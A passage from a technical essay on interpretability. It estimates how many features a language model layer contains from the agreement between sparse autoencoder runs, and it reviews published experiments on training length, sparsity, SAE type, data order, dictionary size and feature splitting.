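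The probability of detecting a feature depends on the SAEs as well as the network, so a count of features above a detection threshold should come with its training conditions. The 16,400 features are those that a TopK SAE with 16,384 latents, 64 of them active per token, finds in about a third of runs or more after training on this text. A larger dictionary might find some of the rarer ones in every run.

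The threshold also determines what the count is useful for. Paulo and Belrose found that some latents that appear in only one run have a clear meaning, so a strict threshold would exclude features that a researcher could recognise and might want to know about. The removal tests showed that leaving them out makes little difference to a description of how the layer usually works. But it would matter for a safety case that depends on having seen every feature, because the excluded features are the hardest part of the list to complete.

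## How data, training length and sparsity change the estimate

The number of features in a layer should not depend on how researchers train their SAEs, because the network stays frozen while they change the amount of data, the number of active latents or the type of SAE. Several experiments have varied these settings, so their results can be used to test the simplest estimate, F/s, the dictionary size divided by the shared fraction. This estimate is too low when some features are easier to find than others. Training can affect how much features differ in this way, so the estimate could shift somewhat even if the features stay the same. The totals below are again new calculations from published percentages.

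In a field survey where all species are equally easy to find, the observers' effort cancels out of the estimate, because a hurried observer's shorter list offsets the smaller overlap. An SAE has F latents however badly it is trained, so nothing offsets a smaller overlap and the estimate rises.

Suppose only a share g of each dictionary's latents represent real features and the rest are peculiar to the run. Each run then finds gF of the layer's N features. If all features are equally easy to find, two runs share (gF)²/N of them, so s is g²F/N and

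$$\frac{F}{s} = \frac{N}{g^2}$$

If only half the latents are real, the estimate is four times too high. The formula also applies to dead latents, which take up places in the dictionary but detect nothing.

### From 5 million to 50 million activations

In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on 5, 25 and 50 million activations to find out how much data an SAE needs. They compared each one with a reference SAE of the same type and size, trained on 500 million activations, and counted shared latents with Paulo and Belrose's strict test. The table gives their results for BatchTopK, a variant of TopK that keeps the largest activations across a whole batch, so the number of active latents can vary from token to token.

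| Activations used | Qwen3-8B: shared | Qwen3-8B: F/s | Gemma 2 2B: shared | Gemma 2 2B: F/s if F = 16,384 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 1.14% | 5.7 million | 2.20% | 745,000 |
| 25 million | 8.83% | 742,000 | 16.94% | 97,000 |
| 50 million | 18.24% | 359,000 | 28.86% | 57,000 |

The Qwen dictionaries all had 65,536 latents. For Gemma, the team trained dictionaries of two sizes but does not state which size these percentages describe. Their main BatchTopK results use the smaller size, 16,384 latents. If the percentages describe the larger size, the Gemma totals would be four times as high. Ten times as much data reduced the estimate by a factor of 16 for Qwen and, whichever size was used, by a factor of 13 for Gemma.

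Reconstruction quality barely reflects this problem. One common measure, loss recovered, is 1 if replacing the real activations with the SAE's reconstruction leaves the model's text predictions equally good, and 0 if it harms them as much as deleting the activations. For Qwen SAEs with about 80 active latents per token, loss recovered was 0.984 after training on 5 million activations, 0.986 after 50 million and 0.989 after 500 million. A researcher who checked only this measure would probably accept all three SAEs.

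The comparison pairs a short run with a long one, whereas a repeat survey would use two runs of equal length. Ghosh and colleagues do not mention seeds, but two of the three matched pairs they describe have the same position in both dictionaries (2782 for one pair and 1507 for the other). This would almost never happen by chance, so the short and long runs probably started from the same weights. Shared starting weights should make runs more alike, so SAEs with different seeds might give even larger estimates.

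The runs may also differ in length as well as data, but it is unclear by how much. The team reports using the same number of optimisation steps for every data budget, but also using each activation only once. In batches of 2,048, 5 million activations last about 2,400 steps and 500 million last about 244,000. If the smaller budgets meant fewer steps, their SAEs may have stopped training too early.

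Many latents in the short runs seem to be unfinished. In the Gemma SAE trained on 5 million activations, matching by encoder vectors and matching by decoder vectors gave the same partner for 66.6% of latents, although only 2.2% passed the strict test. The matched decoder vectors had an average similarity of 0.454. If these are the same features at an earlier stage of learning, misidentification makes the estimate too high.

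A latent and its partner can represent different things when they are only moderately similar. In one pair of ReLU latents with an average similarity between 0.4 and 0.6, the latent from the short run responded to medical words, while its partner responded to mathematical expressions and code. Shared starting weights could also explain part of the agreement about partners, since two latents that start with the same weights may remain each other's closest match even if they learn different things.

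Ghosh and colleagues prove that a reduced-data SAE and a full-data SAE eventually learn the same dictionary under four conditions. The two SAEs must have the same objective, the average loss on the sample must approach the true average, training must approach the best solution, and all best solutions must contain the same features, in any order. Under these conditions, s approaches 1 as data increase, so the estimate F/s approaches F, the dictionary size the experimenter chose, even if the layer has many more features.

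### Longer training with different seeds

The estimate falls similarly in a second experiment, where the seeds do differ. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* describes three TopK runs on the residual stream after layer 3 of Pythia-70M, with 8,192 latents, 64 active per token. The researchers compared the runs at six points between 50 million and 1 billion training tokens. They called a latent stable if it had a nearest-neighbour match in both other runs, and unstable if it had a match in neither. Among the latents in these two groups, the stable share rose from 15% to 76%.

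The stable share, q, is the fraction of all latents that have a match in both of the other runs, while s is the fraction that have a match in a single other run. If a latent matches each of the other runs independently with probability p, then s is the average of p over the dictionary and q is the average of p², so s lies between q and √q. After 1 billion tokens q was 64.2%, which puts F/s between 10,200 and 12,800. After 50 million tokens q was at most 15%, so F/s was at least 21,000.

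Gerasimov and colleagues tracked training from 10 million to 10 billion tokens in the GPT-2 setting of their main experiment. The unstable share fell early, then approached a plateau of about 8%, compared with 9.8% at 1 billion tokens. The stable share kept rising, but more and more slowly. An unstable share of 8% would represent 25,000 to 126,000 distinct features in 96 runs, by the same weighting that gave 31,000 to 154,000 at 1 billion tokens. Ten times as much training therefore removes less than a fifth of these features. Too little training can explain much of the disagreement between short runs, but it does not seem to explain all of it.

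These trends make it hard to use F/s even as a lower bound. If every estimate were a valid lower bound on the number of features, the highest would be the most informative. But the highest values come from the SAEs with the least training, whose unmatched latents are least likely to be real features. Short runs would have to be discarded first, and reconstruction quality is a poor guide to which runs are too short.

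### The number of active latents

The Pythia-70M experiment also varied k, the number of latents that can be active on a token. The table shows the results after 1 billion tokens. A latent counts as live if it activated at least 100 times on 1.31 million test tokens. The last column replaces F with the number of live latents and assumes that all stable latents are live.

| k | Live | Stable | F/s, all latents | Estimate, live latents only |
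|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 97.3% | 64.2% | 10,200 to 12,800 | 9,800 to 12,100 |
| 128 | 89.4% | 55.7% | 11,000 to 14,700 | 9,300 to 11,800 |
| 256 | 21.4% | 3.4% | 44,000 to 241,000 | 4,400 to 11,000 |

With all latents included, raising k from 64 to 256 multiplies the estimate by at least three and perhaps by more than 20. Most of this increase comes from counting dead latents. At k = 256, 69.3% of the latents never activated, and only about 1,750 were live. By the formula above, with g = 0.214, including the dead latents inflates the estimate by a factor of 22.

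*Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* concludes that dead latents do not explain the drop in stability, because even among live latents only about 16% are stable at k = 256. But runs with fewer live latents produce shorter lists of features, and two shorter lists drawn from the same total normally share a smaller fraction. After correcting for this, the three ranges overlap at around 10,000 to 11,000 features, so the results are compatible with a single total for the layer. This is the most favourable evidence for the estimate in any of these experiments, but it is weak, because the range at k = 256 is so wide that the true values could differ by a factor of two. An SAE that can use 256 latents to describe a vector of 512 numbers is also barely sparse, and may be a poor way to find features.

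A second team's results for the same layer of the same model fit this total badly. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* reports results for TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents and k between 40 and 320. Without an added penalty, fewer than 10% of the latents had a nearest-neighbour match in another run, which gives an estimate of more than 164,000 features.

Dead latents are probably not the reason this time. The team drew 300 latents at random from the SAE with k = 40, and a language model gave valid explanations for all of them, which it could do only if they activated on some texts. The dictionaries were twice as large as those in the other experiment, and the training may have differed in other ways. The two teams' estimates differ by a factor of more than ten, even though both studied the same layer with the same type of SAE.

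### ReLU, TopK and other SAE types

Gerasimov and colleagues compared several types of SAE on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents. The types included ReLU, TopK, JumpReLU and HierarchicalTopK, which trains one dictionary to work with different numbers of active latents. The last column below shows how many distinct features the unstable latents would represent in 96 runs.

| SAE type | Active latents per token | Explained variance | Unstable | Distinct features from unstable latents |
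|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 900 to 4,700 |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 0.876 | 2.8% | 8,800 to 44,000 |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 5.3% | 17,000 to 83,000 |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 31,000 to 154,000 |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 11.8% | 37,000 to 186,000 |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 3.8% | 12,000 to 60,000 |

With about the same number of active latents, TopK gives over 30 times as many unstable features as ReLU. The ReLU SAE explains less of the variance, so it may agree across seeds because it leaves out the difficult features. But this probably isn't a general explanation, because a TopK SAE and a JumpReLU SAE both explain 90.2% of the variance, and the unstable share is still three times as high for TopK. Choosing the SAE with the best reconstruction would therefore not settle which count to use.

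Among the TopK SAEs, increasing the number of active latents improves reconstruction but also increases the unstable share. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that a stricter limit on active latents leaves fewer ways to divide up the activations. A ReLU SAE's L1 penalty may have a similar effect, because it can favour one of several dictionaries that reconstruct the data equally well. Paulo and Belrose had also found less agreement between seeds at higher k, and less for TopK than for ReLU SAEs at the same sparsity.

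The type of SAE affects the unstable share much more than the layer does. When the team trained TopK SAEs of the same size on three layers of GPT-2, the unstable share was 21.9% at layer 4, 8.0% at layer 7 and 3.1% at layer 10. The share varies by a factor of seven across these layers, but the table shows a factor of about 40 between SAE types at a single layer. Shares from two different layers are therefore comparable only if both come from the same training recipe. Under that condition, overlap could still serve as a relative index, even if it doesn't count every feature.

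The training objective matters too. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) trained three kinds of ReLU SAE on GPT-2's residual stream, each starting with 46,080 latents. The first was trained to reconstruct the activations, as usual. The second, called end-to-end, was trained to keep the model's output probabilities unchanged when its reconstruction replaced the activations. The third was trained to do the same while also preserving the activations of later layers.

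SAEs trained to reconstruct the activations at one layer learned similar features from different seeds, as did SAEs trained to preserve both the network's output and its later activations. End-to-end SAEs, trained to preserve only the output, learned quite different features from different seeds. Braun and colleagues infer that many sets of features can produce the same output by different routes through the network, and that requiring the SAE to preserve later activations rules most of them out. They also compared one SAE of each kind, chosen to have roughly similar effects on the model's predictions. The single-layer SAE had about 26,000 live latents, the end-to-end SAE about 22,000, and the SAE that also preserved later activations about 15,000. Both the number of live latents and the overlap between seeds therefore depend on what the SAE is trained to preserve.

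### Methods that make runs agree

*Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* tests an L2 penalty as a way to make SAEs more stable. The penalty adds a small multiple of the sum of the squared weights to the loss. In the Pythia-70M experiment, each decoder vector had a fixed length of 1, so the penalty could only shrink the encoder. With the penalty, the strictly shared fraction of live latents rose from under 2% to about 35%. Here, a latent counts as live if its encoder and decoder vectors have a cosine similarity above 0.1.

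At k = 40, the penalty also reduced the number of live latents from 16,384 to 1,699. The estimate for the same network fell from more than 819,000 to about 4,900, a factor of over 160, partly because there were fewer live latents and partly because agreement between seeds was greater.

The researchers suspect that the penalty mostly selects a suitable dictionary size, and that an ordinary SAE with about 1,500 latents would learn similar features, but they have not yet tested this. They cite Martin-Linares and Ling, who retrained an SAE repeatedly, keeping only the latents that mattered most for the model's predictions, and ended with 197 out of 65,000. They think such results suggest that ordinary dictionaries contain many redundant latents. If so, the smaller estimate may be closer to the truth, because a feature that several latents represent should count only once.

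The evidence on whether the surviving latents are better is mixed. The researchers added a latent's decoder vector to the model's activations during text generation and had a language model judge whether the text moved towards the latent's supposed topic. The judge found that it did in 13.0% of attempts with the penalty and 6.3% without it. But these attempts used only latents with a valid explanation, which 185 of 300 sampled latents had with the penalty, against all 300 without it. They also warn that so many dead latents make the method unsuitable when complete coverage matters. Dropping rare but real features would lower the estimate just as effectively as removing duplicates.

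Even the starting weights can change the estimate this much. In one experiment, SAEs with 1,568 latents were trained directly on the pixels of handwritten digits. Starting the encoder and decoder from the same weights, and fixing the length of the decoder vectors, raised the share of latents with a nearest-neighbour match from 3.6% to 48.3%, which lowers the estimate from about 44,000 features to about 3,200. Adding the L2 penalty then raised the strictly shared fraction from 1.7% to 12.5% but reduced the nearest-neighbour share to 42.9%. The penalty lowers the estimate under strict matching and raises it slightly under nearest-neighbour matching.

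Gerasimov and colleagues also tried giving more weight to reconstruction errors in directions where the activations vary little. This reduced the unstable share but substantially lowered the explained variance. They also cite Cho and colleagues, who report that SAEs agree more across seeds when they are trained on text that the model itself generated. In the extreme case, a researcher could give every run the same seed and the same data, which would make s equal to 1 and the estimate equal to F. Greater agreement is therefore useful evidence about the network only if the method itself doesn't produce the agreement.

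### Runs that see the same data in the same order

Most multi-seed experiments keep the training data and its order constant, as well as the network. In the experiments by Paulo and Belrose, by Gerasimov and colleagues, and in the Pythia-70M study on predicting stability, every run used the same activations in the same order. This should make the runs agree more than they would if each used different activations or a different order.

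The effect on the estimate follows from the variance. Write p(D) for the probability that a run finds a given feature when it sees the data in order D. Two runs with separate, randomly chosen orders both find the feature with probability (E[p(D)])², where E is the average over orders. For two runs that share an order, the probability is

$$E\left[p(D)^2\right] = \left(E[p(D)]\right)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(p(D))$$

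The variance is never negative, so a shared order can only increase the expected overlap, which lowers the estimate. Suppose a run finds a feature with probability 0.9 under half of all orders and 0.1 under the other half. Two runs with separate orders both find it 25% of the time, but two runs with the same order both find it 41% of the time. If every feature behaved like this, the estimate would be only 61% of the true total. Adding more seeds would not reveal the problem, because all the runs would still share the same order.

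*Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* names the shared order as a main limitation. The shared order probably contributes to the high average similarity between a latent and its closest counterpart in another run, which was 0.79 for Pythia-70M and 0.76 for GPT-2. The paper did not test how many latents would remain stable with a different order, so the size of the bias is unknown.

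To remove the dependence on data order, each run could use a separate random sample from one large collection of text, or the same sample shuffled differently. Neither would change which features are common in the data. Giving each run a different kind of text would be a worse test, because an SAE trained on computer code and one trained on French novels would probably specialise in different features, making the estimate too high.

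Shared order and insufficient training bias the estimate in opposite directions, but there is no reason to expect the biases to cancel. Insufficient training can inflate the estimate by more than a factor of ten, as in the Gemma and Qwen results. Correcting for shared order also would require at least one experiment that varies the order.

### Predicting detection from a single run

When ecologists cannot repeat a survey often enough to measure how easy each species is to find, they can predict it from observable factors such as the weather or how loudly the species sings. A similar method would let researchers estimate the detection probabilities of SAE features without dozens of training runs.

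*Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* uses a classifier to predict whether a latent is stable, based on six measurements from a single run. These include how often and how strongly the latent activates, and how much worse reconstruction gets without it. The classifier's AUROC, which measures how well it ranks stable latents above unstable ones, was 0.869, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

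The best single predictor was neighbour crowding, the average cosine similarity between a latent's decoder vector and its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. It reached 0.816, while activation frequency, which Song and colleagues had proposed as closely related to agreement between runs, reached only 0.610. Assuming that rare features are the ones other runs miss would therefore be a poor substitute for measured detection probabilities.

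Latents with close neighbours reappeared more often than isolated ones. The researchers had expected the opposite, because crowded regions should offer many alternative ways to place the directions. The result could have been an artefact, since a latent in a crowded region has more chances to match a neighbour of its true counterpart.

Two checks suggest that crowding alone does not explain the matches. Rotating one dictionary at random, which keeps the crowding but destroys any real correspondence, reduced the predictor's performance to chance. Matched latents also activated on the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90, compared with at most 0.03 for the second-best match. One explanation the team offers is that crowded regions hold important concepts that every run has to represent.

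One would turn such predictions into a count by adding up 1/p for all latents in a run, as with the measured reappearance rates for GPT-2. This requires accurate probabilities, but AUROC depends only on how the latents are ranked. If a classifier halved every predicted probability, its AUROC would stay the same but the estimated number of features would double.

The published classifier does not give suitable probabilities, because the researchers weighted the two groups to count equally in training. In the runs with 1 billion tokens, 76% of the labelled latents were stable, so a latent with a predicted score of 50% would be stable about 76% of the time. This is easy to correct. It is harder to correct for the training data, which included only the two extreme groups and left out latents with a match in just one of the other two runs.

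The rarest features are again the main difficulty. A latent with a 5% chance of a match in any other run has no match in two other runs about 90% of the time, and one with a 0.1% chance has none 99.8% of the time. A classifier trained on three seeds would give nearly all of these latents the same label, but the first kind should count as 20 features each and the second as 1,000. Learning the difference would require many more runs of at least one SAE, such as the 96 for GPT-2. One could then check whether the six measurements separate latents that reappear in 5% of runs from those that almost never do.

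The result would also have to carry over to new SAEs. The classifier transferred well from Pythia-70M to larger Pythia models, with an AUROC of 0.846 on Pythia-160M. It reached 0.772 on GPT-2, but only after the team rescaled the measurements to GPT-2's own averages and spreads. Without rescaling it scored 0.414, which is worse than guessing.

The classifiers transferred less well between training lengths. A classifier fitted after 50 million training tokens scored at most 0.697 on SAEs trained with 1 billion, partly because many more latents were stable by then. Researchers making a single-run estimate would therefore need separate repeated runs for each training recipe, and the estimated total would still depend on the recipe they chose.

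## Dictionaries of different sizes and the unit being counted

If two runs drew equally detectable features from one fixed list, the shared fraction s would double when the dictionary size F doubled, and the estimate F/s would stay the same. In practice, s rises much more slowly or falls. A larger dictionary may contain features that a smaller one missed, but it may also split the same features more finely, and capture–recapture accounts only for the first.

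### Agreement as a sign of the right size

The idea of inferring a feature count from agreement between dictionaries predates the large multi-seed experiments. In 2022 Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge, at the AI safety company Conjecture, wanted to know how large to make a dictionary without knowing how many features the network has. Conjecture's *[Interim research report] Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders* begins with artificial data. The team drew 512 random feature directions in a 256-dimensional space and summed about five of them to make each activation vector.

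Each trained SAE's score was the average, over all true features, of the cosine similarity between the feature and its most similar latent. This mean maximum cosine similarity is 1 if the dictionary contains every feature. SAEs recovered almost all the features when they had one to eight times as many latents as there were features.

A real network has no list of true features to compare with, so the team proposed comparing dictionaries with each other, always looking up the latents of the smaller one in the larger. Suppose the true number is 512. The expected agreement then depends on the sizes:

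| Smaller dictionary | Larger dictionary | Expected agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 512 | Lower, because the smaller one learns blends of features that often occur together |
| 512 | 512 | Highest, because both learn the true features |
| 512 | 1,024 | Highest, because the comparison ignores the larger one's surplus latents |
| 1,024 | 2,048 | Lower, because the smaller one's surplus latents have no counterpart |

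Agreement should therefore peak when the smaller dictionary has the right size, and Conjecture reports that it did on the artificial data. But the first row is doubtful, because a dictionary that is too small might learn only the most common features, as Conjecture notes in passing and as Peng and colleagues' recovery principle would later predict. All its latents would then have exact counterparts in the larger dictionary. Agreement would be high at every size up to 512, and only the size at which it starts to fall would indicate the true number.

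The team then trained SAEs on a six-layer language model with 31 million parameters. The agreement was much weaker than on the artificial data, and they could not tell whether it had peaked within the range of sizes they tried. As a second sign, they looked for dead latents, which on the artificial data had appeared only when the dictionary was too large or the L1 penalty too high. On the language model, no latents died even in the largest dictionaries. The team took this as "very weak, tentative evidence" of more than 100,000 features, or nearly 400 for each of the residual stream's 256 dimensions.

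Sharkey later regretted giving a number, because many people read too much into it. He strongly suspected that the SAEs had too little training, which also inflates estimates based on overlap. He also regretted dividing the L1 penalty by the number of latents, because this weakens the penalty as the dictionary grows, which may partly explain why no latents died. *A small update to the sparse coding interim research report* describes a third sign, based on plateaus in the loss, as the method that made full and partial recovery hardest to tell apart.

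### Latents with and without a counterpart

An average similarity can hide two different groups of latents. *[Replication] Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Small Transformers* found that average agreement fell as dictionaries grew, while the number of latents with a very close counterpart rose. Huben (2023) examined this pattern in *[Research Update] Sparse Autoencoder features are bimodal*, using six SAEs with 256 to 8,192 latents. The SAEs had different starting weights but were trained on the same 128-dimensional MLP activations from a tiny language model.

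For each latent in a smaller dictionary, Huben computed the highest similarity to any latent in the largest dictionary. The scores had one peak near 1 and another near 0.3. The lower peak looked almost exactly like the scores of random vectors, which also reach about 0.3 because each score is the highest of 8,192 similarities. A latent's scores against two different larger dictionaries were usually both high or both low.

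More than 90% of the latents in the 256-latent dictionary had a close counterpart, compared with fewer than 25% in the 4,096-latent dictionary. For the same layer, dividing the largest dictionary's 8,192 latents by these shares gives Lincoln–Petersen estimates of fewer than 9,100 features with the 256-latent dictionary and more than 32,700 with the 4,096-latent one. Like the other totals below, these estimates are new calculations from published figures.

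The difference could arise because some features are easier to find than others, and a small dictionary probably contains mostly the easy ones. Huben suggests that the latents without a counterpart may be dead, may respond to noise, or may be meaningful features that the larger dictionary missed. It is less likely that the larger dictionary split them into finer latents. A broad latent that had been split should still resemble its parts, so its score should fall somewhere between the two peaks, not at the level of a random vector.

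### Adding latents from a larger SAE to a smaller one

Similarity alone does not show whether an extra latent contains new information. In *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, Bussmann and Leask tested this by adding a latent from a larger SAE to a smaller one and measuring the change in reconstruction error. The error should fall if the latent contains information the smaller SAE had missed. It should rise if the smaller SAE already represented that information, because the combined SAE then adds it to the reconstruction twice.

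They used ReLU SAEs trained on GPT-2's residual stream at layer 8. The table shows what happened when they added each of the 1,536 latents of one SAE, one at a time, to an SAE with 768:

| Highest similarity to a latent in the smaller SAE | Latents | Error fell | Error rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 or less ("novel") | 657 | 628 | 29 |
| Above 0.7 ("reconstruction") | 879 | 281 | 598 |

One of the novel latents responds to the phrase "make sure". Its closest counterpart in the smaller SAE has a similarity of only 0.35 and responds to words such as "suggest" and "note". The smaller SAE also reconstructs text with "make sure" unusually badly. Both findings are expected if the smaller SAE missed this feature. Adding all 657 novel latents to the smaller SAE at once reduced its error by almost 10%.

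In their summary, Bussmann and Leask describe about 35% of the latents in larger SAEs as novel and 65% as similar to those in the smaller one. For the pair in the table, the shares are 43% and 57%. The later paper, *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, repeats the count of 657 but not the 35% and 65% figures. The division is also less clear-cut than the names suggest, because almost a third of the "reconstruction" latents reduced the error.

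The 879 matches cannot serve as the overlap in a capture–recapture estimate, because a list of 768 species and a list of 1,536 can have at most 768 in common. At least 111 of the matched latents must therefore share a counterpart with another latent. Using 879 anyway gives an estimate of 1,342 features, which is fewer than the 1,536 latents in the larger SAE. Allowing each latent only one partner would avoid this, but every additional latent that resembles an already matched one would then count as a feature that the smaller SAE had missed.

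The similarity at which latents start to repeat each other also depends on the model. For two SAEs trained on Gemma 2 2B, it was about 0.4 instead of 0.7, so the usual threshold would count some latents as unmatched even though the other dictionary contains most of their information.

### Splitting and combining

In a comment on their report, Bussmann and Leask give a simple example of feature splitting. The SAE with 768 latents has a latent that responds to weekday names in general, while the SAE with 49,152 latents has separate ones for Monday, Tuesday and so on, as well as some that respond to several days. The general latent points roughly towards the average of the seven single-day latents.

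Whether these latents match depends on how similar the days are to each other. If every pair of days has cosine similarity c, the similarity between the average direction and any one day is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1+6c}{7}}$$

For c = 0.5 this is 0.76, so all seven days match the general latent under nearest-neighbour matching. For c = 0.3 it is 0.63, and none of them match. One latent in the small dictionary and seven in the large one then count as unmatched, although both SAEs represent the days of the week.

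Larger dictionaries can also combine features. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes, each with its own direction. A small SAE can use six latents, two of which activate for a blue square. A larger SAE can use nine, one for each combination, so that only one activates. If the directions for blue and square are perpendicular and both are present at strength 1, the L1 penalty is 2λ with separate latents but 1.41λ with a combined one. Training therefore favours the combination when the dictionary is large enough, even if the network treats colour and shape independently. With ten colours and ten shapes, the count would be 20 with separate latents or 100 with combined ones.

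*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* looks for such combinations with a meta-SAE, an SAE trained on the decoder vectors of another SAE. The researchers trained one with 2,304 meta-latents on the 49,152 decoder vectors of a GPT-2 SAE, and it describes each vector with about four meta-latents. A latent for Albert Einstein was made up of meta-latents for scientists, famous people, German, astronomy, electricity and words that start with E.

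In a test of the decompositions, GPT-4o-mini read the descriptions of a latent's meta-latents and picked the correct latent from five candidates 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE with 3,072 latents. The larger dictionary therefore seems to contain many latents that combine directions a smaller one lists separately.

This does not prove that the smaller units are the real ones. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder vectors, so the decomposition misses much of what distinguishes one latent from another. A network could have a separate feature for Einstein whose direction happens to lie close to those for scientists and for German. The figure of 2,304 is also not a count of the network's features, because the researchers chose it.

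They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic, meaning its members cannot be divided. The novel latents show that small dictionaries are incomplete, and the meta-latents suggest that large ones are not atomic. The researchers are unsure whether canonical units exist. They recommend choosing a dictionary size to suit the task, although the best size for detecting a concept with a single latent varied between datasets.

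### One concept in two parts and in three

Taxonomists similarly disagree about where one species ends and the next begins. One botanist may record all the brambles in a wood as a single species, while another divides them into several. If both lists go into the same estimate, the extra names look like species the first botanist missed.

Suppose a network represents 100 concepts, and two SAE runs both find all of them. For 80 concepts, each run has one latent, and the two latents match. Run A divides each of the other 20 into two parts and run B divides each into three, so A has 120 latents and B has 140. The estimate depends on how many of the parts are similar enough to match, with one partner allowed per latent:

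| Matches per divided concept | Overlap | Lincoln–Petersen estimate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 210 |
| One | 100 | 168 |
| Two | 120 | 140 |

None of the estimates is 100. If no parts match, the two runs have 180 different latents between them, and the formula adds 30 more that both runs supposedly missed. The same problem occurs with dictionaries of equal size. If one run splits ten of the 20 concepts into two parts each and the other ten into three, and the second run does the reverse, both have 130 latents and the estimate is 211.

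Suppose a network has 210 separate features, and one run finds 120 of them while the other finds 140. If the runs are independent, the expected overlap is also 80, so we cannot distinguish this network from the one with 100 concepts using the two lists alone. More runs help only if they repeat the same divisions. If every run divides the 20 concepts in a new way, or chooses new directions within a region that all runs share, it adds latents that appear only once, and the Chao bound rises.

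Stitching offers a partial test. A researcher could add each unmatched latent from run B to run A and count it as a missed feature only if the error falls. This should exclude many latents that repeat information, but not all of them. A finer latent can also reduce the error by correcting a coarse one, which may be why 281 of the "reconstruction" latents in the GPT-2 experiment reduced it.

Botanists can agree on a checklist before counting species, genera or families, but no such checklist exists for a network's features. The closest substitute is a fixed dictionary size. This makes runs comparable, but the experimenter still chooses the unit.

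### Agreement between seeds as dictionaries grow

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* also compares GPT-2 SAEs of the same size with each other and finds that 94% of the latents have a match. If this share applied at every size, F/s would be 817 features for SAEs with 768 latents and about 104,600 for those with 98,304, a 128-fold difference even though runs of the same size would agree almost perfectly.

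Pooling dictionaries of different sizes does not reveal a limit either. Bussmann and Leask started with the 768-latent SAE and worked through larger ones, adding a latent to the pool only if its similarity to every latent already there was below 0.7. The pool had 10,485 latents after the 12,288-latent SAE and about 40,000 after the 49,152-latent SAE. Between these points, the number of latents examined grew by a factor of 4.1 and the pool by a factor of 3.8, so the accumulation curve was still almost straight.

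The fall in agreement that Paulo and Belrose found in larger TopK SAEs is not universal. Gerasimov and colleagues trained TopK SAEs of three sizes on three layers of three models. The table compares the smallest size with the largest, using their definitions of stable (a match in at least 95% of other runs) and unstable (a match in at most 5%):

| Model and layer | Stable, F = 16,384 | Stable, F = 65,536 | Unstable, F = 16,384 | Unstable, F = 65,536 |
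|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 4 | 33.9% | 38.7% | 21.9% | 8.8% |
| GPT-2, layer 7 | 44.7% | 43.2% | 8.0% | 5.1% |
| GPT-2, layer 10 | 48.4% | 43.3% | 3.1% | 4.0% |
| Pythia-160M, layer 4 | 42.1% | 63.4% | 13.6% | 4.9% |
| Pythia-160M, layer 7 | 51.3% | 31.6% | 6.2% | 46.8% |
| Pythia-160M, layer 10 | 46.1% | 45.6% | 6.4% | 11.4% |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 7 | 65.3% | 58.8% | 4.2% | 2.1% |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 12 | 56.3% | 48.2% | 1.3% | 2.4% |
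| Gemma 2 2B, layer 18 | 68.1% | 50.9% | 0.5% | 2.0% |

The stable share falls in seven of the nine settings but rises at layer 4 of both GPT-2 and Pythia. The unstable share falls in four settings, so larger dictionaries do not always contain a higher proportion of latents that other seeds lack. At layer 7 of Pythia, the unstable share jumps from 9.6% with 32,768 latents to 46.8% with 65,536. Gerasimov and colleagues do not explain this jump. A large number of dead latents could have caused it.

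The two layers where agreement rises look most like surveys of a fixed list, where larger surveys overlap more, but agreement still rises too slowly to keep the estimate constant. At layer 4 of GPT-2, the stable and unstable shares imply that F/s is at most about 47,600 with the smaller dictionary, and it must be at least 65,536 with the larger dictionary because s cannot exceed 1. By the same comparison, the estimate rises with dictionary size in all nine settings.

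Counting only stable latents does not solve the problem, because their number grew with dictionary size in every setting, by a factor of between 2.5 and 6. At layer 7 of GPT-2, it rose from about 7,300 to 28,300. Some of the additional latents may be rarer features that the larger dictionary has room for in every run. Others may be parts of features that the smaller dictionary already had. For example, if every small SAE has one latent for weekdays and every large SAE has seven, the count of stable latents for weekdays rises from one to seven.

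One could therefore count a latent only if it reappears both in dictionaries trained with other seeds and in larger dictionaries. In Peng and colleagues' experiments, at least 14% of the latents reappeared across seeds but not across sizes. Requiring both would exclude these latents, but the count could then never exceed the size of the smallest dictionary compared.

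## Synthetic activations with a known number of features

Nobody knows how many features GPT-2 or Pythia has, so researchers cannot check estimates from these models against a correct answer. They can check estimates from synthetic activations, like those in Conjecture's early tests, because they choose the features. In such tests, the estimate is too high when runs learn different directions for the same feature, and too low when every run misses the same features.

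### Twenty features in a plane

Gerasimov and colleagues built a synthetic model to test their explanation of unstable latents. It has 100 features in 32 dimensions. Eighty point in unrelated directions, and the other 20 lie in one plane. Each activation vector is the sum of eight randomly chosen features at strength 1. They trained TopK SAEs with different seeds to reconstruct these vectors.

The 80 unrelated features reappeared in almost every run, and their latents pointed almost exactly in the true directions. The 20 features in the plane had a reappearance rate of only about 0.25, and their latents were much less accurate. Changing the dimension of the shared region or the number of active features produced the same split.

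If each run has 100 latents, one per feature, the mean reappearance rate is 0.85 and the Lincoln–Petersen estimate is 100/0.85, or about 118. Weighting each latent by the inverse of its reappearance rate gives 80/1 + 20/0.25, or 160. These totals and those below are new calculations from published figures.

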